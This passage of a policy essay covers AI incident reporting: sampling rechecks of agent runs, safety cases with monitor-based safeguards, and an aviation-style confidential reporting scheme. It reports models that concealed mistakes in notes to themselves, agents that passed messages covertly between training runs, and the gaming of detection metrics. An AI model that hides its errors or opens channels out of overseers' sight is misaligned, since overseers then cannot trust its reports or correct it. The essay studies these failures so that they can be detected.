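Rechecking a random sample is a good way to find common problems but a weak test for rare incidents. If the fictional developer had misclassified 1 percent of its runs, an evaluator who rechecked 2,000 would expect to find about 20 errors. But if the evaluator rechecks 2,000 runs that the developer had cleared and finds nothing, they can use the 3/n rule to exclude only a rate of missed cases above 15 per 10,000, which is ten times the rate the developer reported.

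The evaluator should therefore draw the original sample, recheck part of it, and plant the known cases. It can also check a larger share of the runs where problems are more likely, such as those with internet access, provided it weights the results to represent all runs. All of this requires complete records, which the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack didn't have at first. According to Shora's article in the Hindustan Times, they also couldn't question the model involved.

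The board and the regulator should receive the same figures as the public, with any extra detail in marked sections. Then a director who sees a figure that differs from the published one knows that something is wrong. If the reports are separate, each reader may assume that someone else has the worrying figures.

### Safety cases

The rewritten report supports one claim about common failures, but a developer has to combine many claims to argue that a catastrophe is unlikely. It can combine them in a safety case, the kind of document BAE prepared for the Nimrod. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments for deploying a system, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that they also cover development, since a model can do damage before its release.

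A safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument that AI developers use. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a given harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. The argument for the fictional agent might run as follows.

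| Part of the case | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The agent won't cause serious damage to systems outside its task | A confirmed case of such damage |
| Ability | It can't break into well-defended systems | An evaluator gets it to do so |
| Safeguards | Monitors stop at least 95 percent of attempts in time | They stop fewer in a staged test |
| Tendency | It rarely attempts an intrusion | Reviewers find more attempts than predicted |
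| Assumption | Staged attempts resemble real ones | A real attempt uses a method nobody staged |

The last column keeps the format honest. As the Nimrod Review found, a safety case becomes mere paperwork when its writers assume the conclusion.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases. They cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external use of the finished model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should clean up training tasks that reward cheating and attack their own sandboxes with partly trained models. They should also track how often a model recognises a test, with set levels that block further progress. A live monitor should be able to alert someone on call and automatically pause a run.

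Several of these measures would make a report easier to check. OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them later, which an evaluator needs to recompute anything. It also recommends monitors with high recall, which catch a large share of the misbehaviour that occurs. A developer could publish that share, as the fictional developer did. To turn a list of safeguards into an argument, the developer still has to say how much protection each one provides, why they wouldn't all fail together, and what result would change its mind.

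OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they can't yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought that fully implementing it would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice. By 18 November, OpenAI had said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. It said a board committee "may" oversee these decisions. Outsiders would learn more if OpenAI published a safety case with the reviewers' objections and its answers to them.

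### Reports for learning and reports for punishment

A report that helps others avoid a mistake is also evidence against whoever made it. Suppose a violation carries a penalty P, hiding it carries a further penalty H, and the regulator discovers a hidden violation with probability d. If the regulator punishes the violation either way, reporting is cheaper only when:

P < d(P + H)

In California, both penalties could be as high as $1 million. If they are equal, a developer that wants to minimise its expected fines should report a violation of its framework only if the regulator is more than 50% likely to discover it anyway. If the regulator waives P for prompt reports, reporting is cheaper if there is any chance of discovery.

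Aviation has used such a waiver for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) removes names and other identifying details, warns the industry of hazards and publishes reports in a database. If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within 10 days, the FAA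 normally waives the penalty. The waiver excludes accidents, crimes, deliberate violations and pilots with a recent record of violations.

NASA warns that the number of reports about a problem in its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can't show how common the problem is, because people choose whether to report. NASA doesn't verify most of the reports, and once it has removed the names, nobody can ask the reporter for more detail. NASA can use the reports to find problems such as a confusing chart, but not to measure whether flying has become safer.

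AI has several reporting schemes, but none works like this.

| Scheme | Does it cover events that hurt nobody? | Can a report lead to a penalty? | What do other developers learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Only if a model deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk | Yes | An anonymous annual summary |
| EU code of practice | Some, including theft of a model's weights | Yes | Nothing automatically |
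| OpenAI's voluntary framework | Yes, if OpenAI decides to disclose them | It gives no protection from the law | Whatever OpenAI publishes |
| ASRS | Yes, this is its main purpose | Normally not, if the violation was inadvertent | Anonymous reports and alerts |

OpenAI introduced its voluntary scheme on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a model acting against its instructions or safety limits. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, so the most complex cases could take the longest to reach the public.

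The scheme should still be an improvement. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* reported OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI now intends to publish before it has fully explained a problem, and other developers can act on such reports. One of the first six reports described agents that used an internal software repository to pass messages between separate training runs, and any developer could check its own systems for the same channel.

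Like ASRS reports, these six can't show how common the behaviour is. OpenAI said so, and added that they weren't a complete record, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. One report did include a rate. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reported that OpenAI detected models writing notes to themselves to conceal mistakes or other misbehaviour in 2.15 percent of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 percent for GPT-6 Astra. That is an eightfold drop, but to compare the rates, readers would need to know that the monitor and the mix of tasks stayed the same.

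An AI version of ASRS would have to protect employees from dismissal as well as developers from fines. Pilots mainly fear the regulator, but employees of an AI developer may fear their employer more, especially since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve than in aviation, because only a few companies train the most capable models and a detailed description could identify one of them.

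Developers could report near misses in confidence to a separate agency that cannot fine anyone, while regulators kept their powers over actual harm, deliberate violations and concealment. Developers would still publish total counts, so the number of mistakes would be public even though the details were confidential.

### Would the rules survive contact with real organisations?

Small organisations would struggle with the sampling. At five minutes per run, reviewing 40,000 runs takes over 3,300 hours. Precision depends mainly on how many cases reviewers find, so a developer with 2 million runs needs about as large a sample as one with 200 million. A small developer could have software do a first reading and use planted cases to measure what it misses, or report a wide interval and admit that it knows little. The other rules take less work. A nonprofit needs only an afternoon or so to write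 down its targets and their probabilities in advance and to list the projects it abandoned.

Some details could help attackers. The rewritten report contains no method for defeating a safeguard, but an attacker could use even a detection rate to estimate the odds of getting caught. The developer could delay publishing that figure until it has improved the monitor, say in the report that it is missing, and give it to the regulator immediately. It should also keep the planted cases secret, since a future model could learn to recognise them from published examples.

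Getting developers to report candidly is harder, because a developer that reports 500 unauthorised actions looks worse than a rival that reports 37 passed tests, even if the rival's agent is more dangerous. As in Dye's model of disclosure, readers can't treat the rival's silence about unauthorised actions as proof of a bad result. OpenAI's six reports made headlines that a developer with the same problems and no reporting scheme would have avoided.

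OpenAI has argued that common standards would let companies keep developing more capable models without putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. In September it proposed international technical standards, including shared ways to classify and report incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Governments would decide whether to write the standards into law. Mowshowitz reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. A body run by three of the largest developers would have expertise in the subject, but it could define incidents to suit its founders.

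A standard also needs a measure that outsiders can check. OpenAI suggested basing capability limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The company calculates its published perplexity values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Its chief scientist has acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories.

People will try to game the new figures too. Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of obvious cases and 30 percent of subtle ones. An evaluator who plants equal numbers of each gets a detection rate of 60 percent and an estimate of 500 unauthorised actions. If the developer plants only obvious cases, the detection rate rises to 90 percent and the estimate falls to 333. The developer could also narrow its definition of "unauthorised" or predict a rate so high that the prediction can't fail. The design therefore depends on an outsider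 drawing the sample and planting the cases, under definitions that the developer can't change alone.

### What a developer can do alone, and what needs a law

A developer can adopt some of the rules immediately by stating refutable claims, publishing its thresholds before testing, listing every change to its framework and marking its redactions. These steps take little effort and reveal little that could help an attacker. Donors can require much the same from nonprofits in a grant agreement.

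The law should still require companies to list the changes in each new version of their safety frameworks, because a voluntary practice can fail when it matters most. Anthropic's largest revision, for example, had no redline. The change to the law would be small. California already requires companies to justify their changes and could require a list as well. The EU's AI Office receives every new version, so it could check each list against the text.

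Readers need a common standard to compare developers' exposure and rates of harm. Someone has to define a run, an unauthorised action and a serious incident, as the American Petroleum Institute did for leaks. A standard alone won't make a developer publish bad figures while its rivals publish nothing, so a law needs to require all developers to report failed tests and incident rates. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Such requirements could include reporting these figures.

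Independent sampling also needs legal backing, so that evaluators don't depend on the developer's goodwill. A law could guarantee them access to the records, require that they be paid from a common fund, and waive penalties for near misses that developers report promptly. It should not base fines on the published incident rate, because the easiest way for a developer to lower that rate would be to detect fewer incidents.
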